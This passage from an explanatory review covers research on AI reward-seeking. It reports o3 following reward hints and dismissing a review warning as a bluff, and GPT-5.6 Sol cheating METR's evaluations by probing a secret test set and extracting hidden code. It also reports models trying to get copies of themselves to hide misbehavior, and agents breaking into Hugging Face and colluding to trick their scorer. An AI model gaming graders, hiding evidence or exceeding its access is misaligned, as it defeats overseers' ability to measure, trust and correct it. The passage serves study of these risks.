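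Neither breaking a promise nor choosing a loop alters the evaluator, however. These tests show that a model's behavior can depend on what it believes its grader rewards, which a planner would need, but not whether the model would take control of the grader if it could. In addition, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.

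The tests also can't show why a model seeks reward. It might seek reward as an end in itself or to prevent changes to some other goal, and it would follow the grader in these experiments either way.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, another LessWrong post, led to an argument about this distinction. In its test, the instructions call for an odd or even number, but a hint indicates that the opposite choice earns the reward. o3 followed the hint more often late in its training than earlier, even when the researchers encoded the hint in a programming language known for being hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint after a warning that people would review its reasoning, and in some of those cases it dismissed the warning as a bluff.

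One commenter argued that only a model seeking immediate reward would do this, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid exposing itself so easily. The reply was that the model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to expect any penalty for following the hint, and that it could have learned to seek rewards as a useful rule of thumb whatever its other goals. The reply seems right that this behavior is consistent with both kinds of model, although its author doubted that this particular model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal.

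### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 cheating had become common enough to spoil a standard measurement. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended mainly on how METR counted the attempts to cheat:

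| Attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval in the second row is very wide because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

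Sol's methods look more like plans than fixed habits. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a secret test set, which only makes sense as preparation for a later answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result. Both exploits took information from the evaluator but did not necessarily change it, so they are weaker evidence of tampering than o3's redefined equality test. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

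METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 worked together for days to trick their scorer into accepting cheats. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and that METR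 expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
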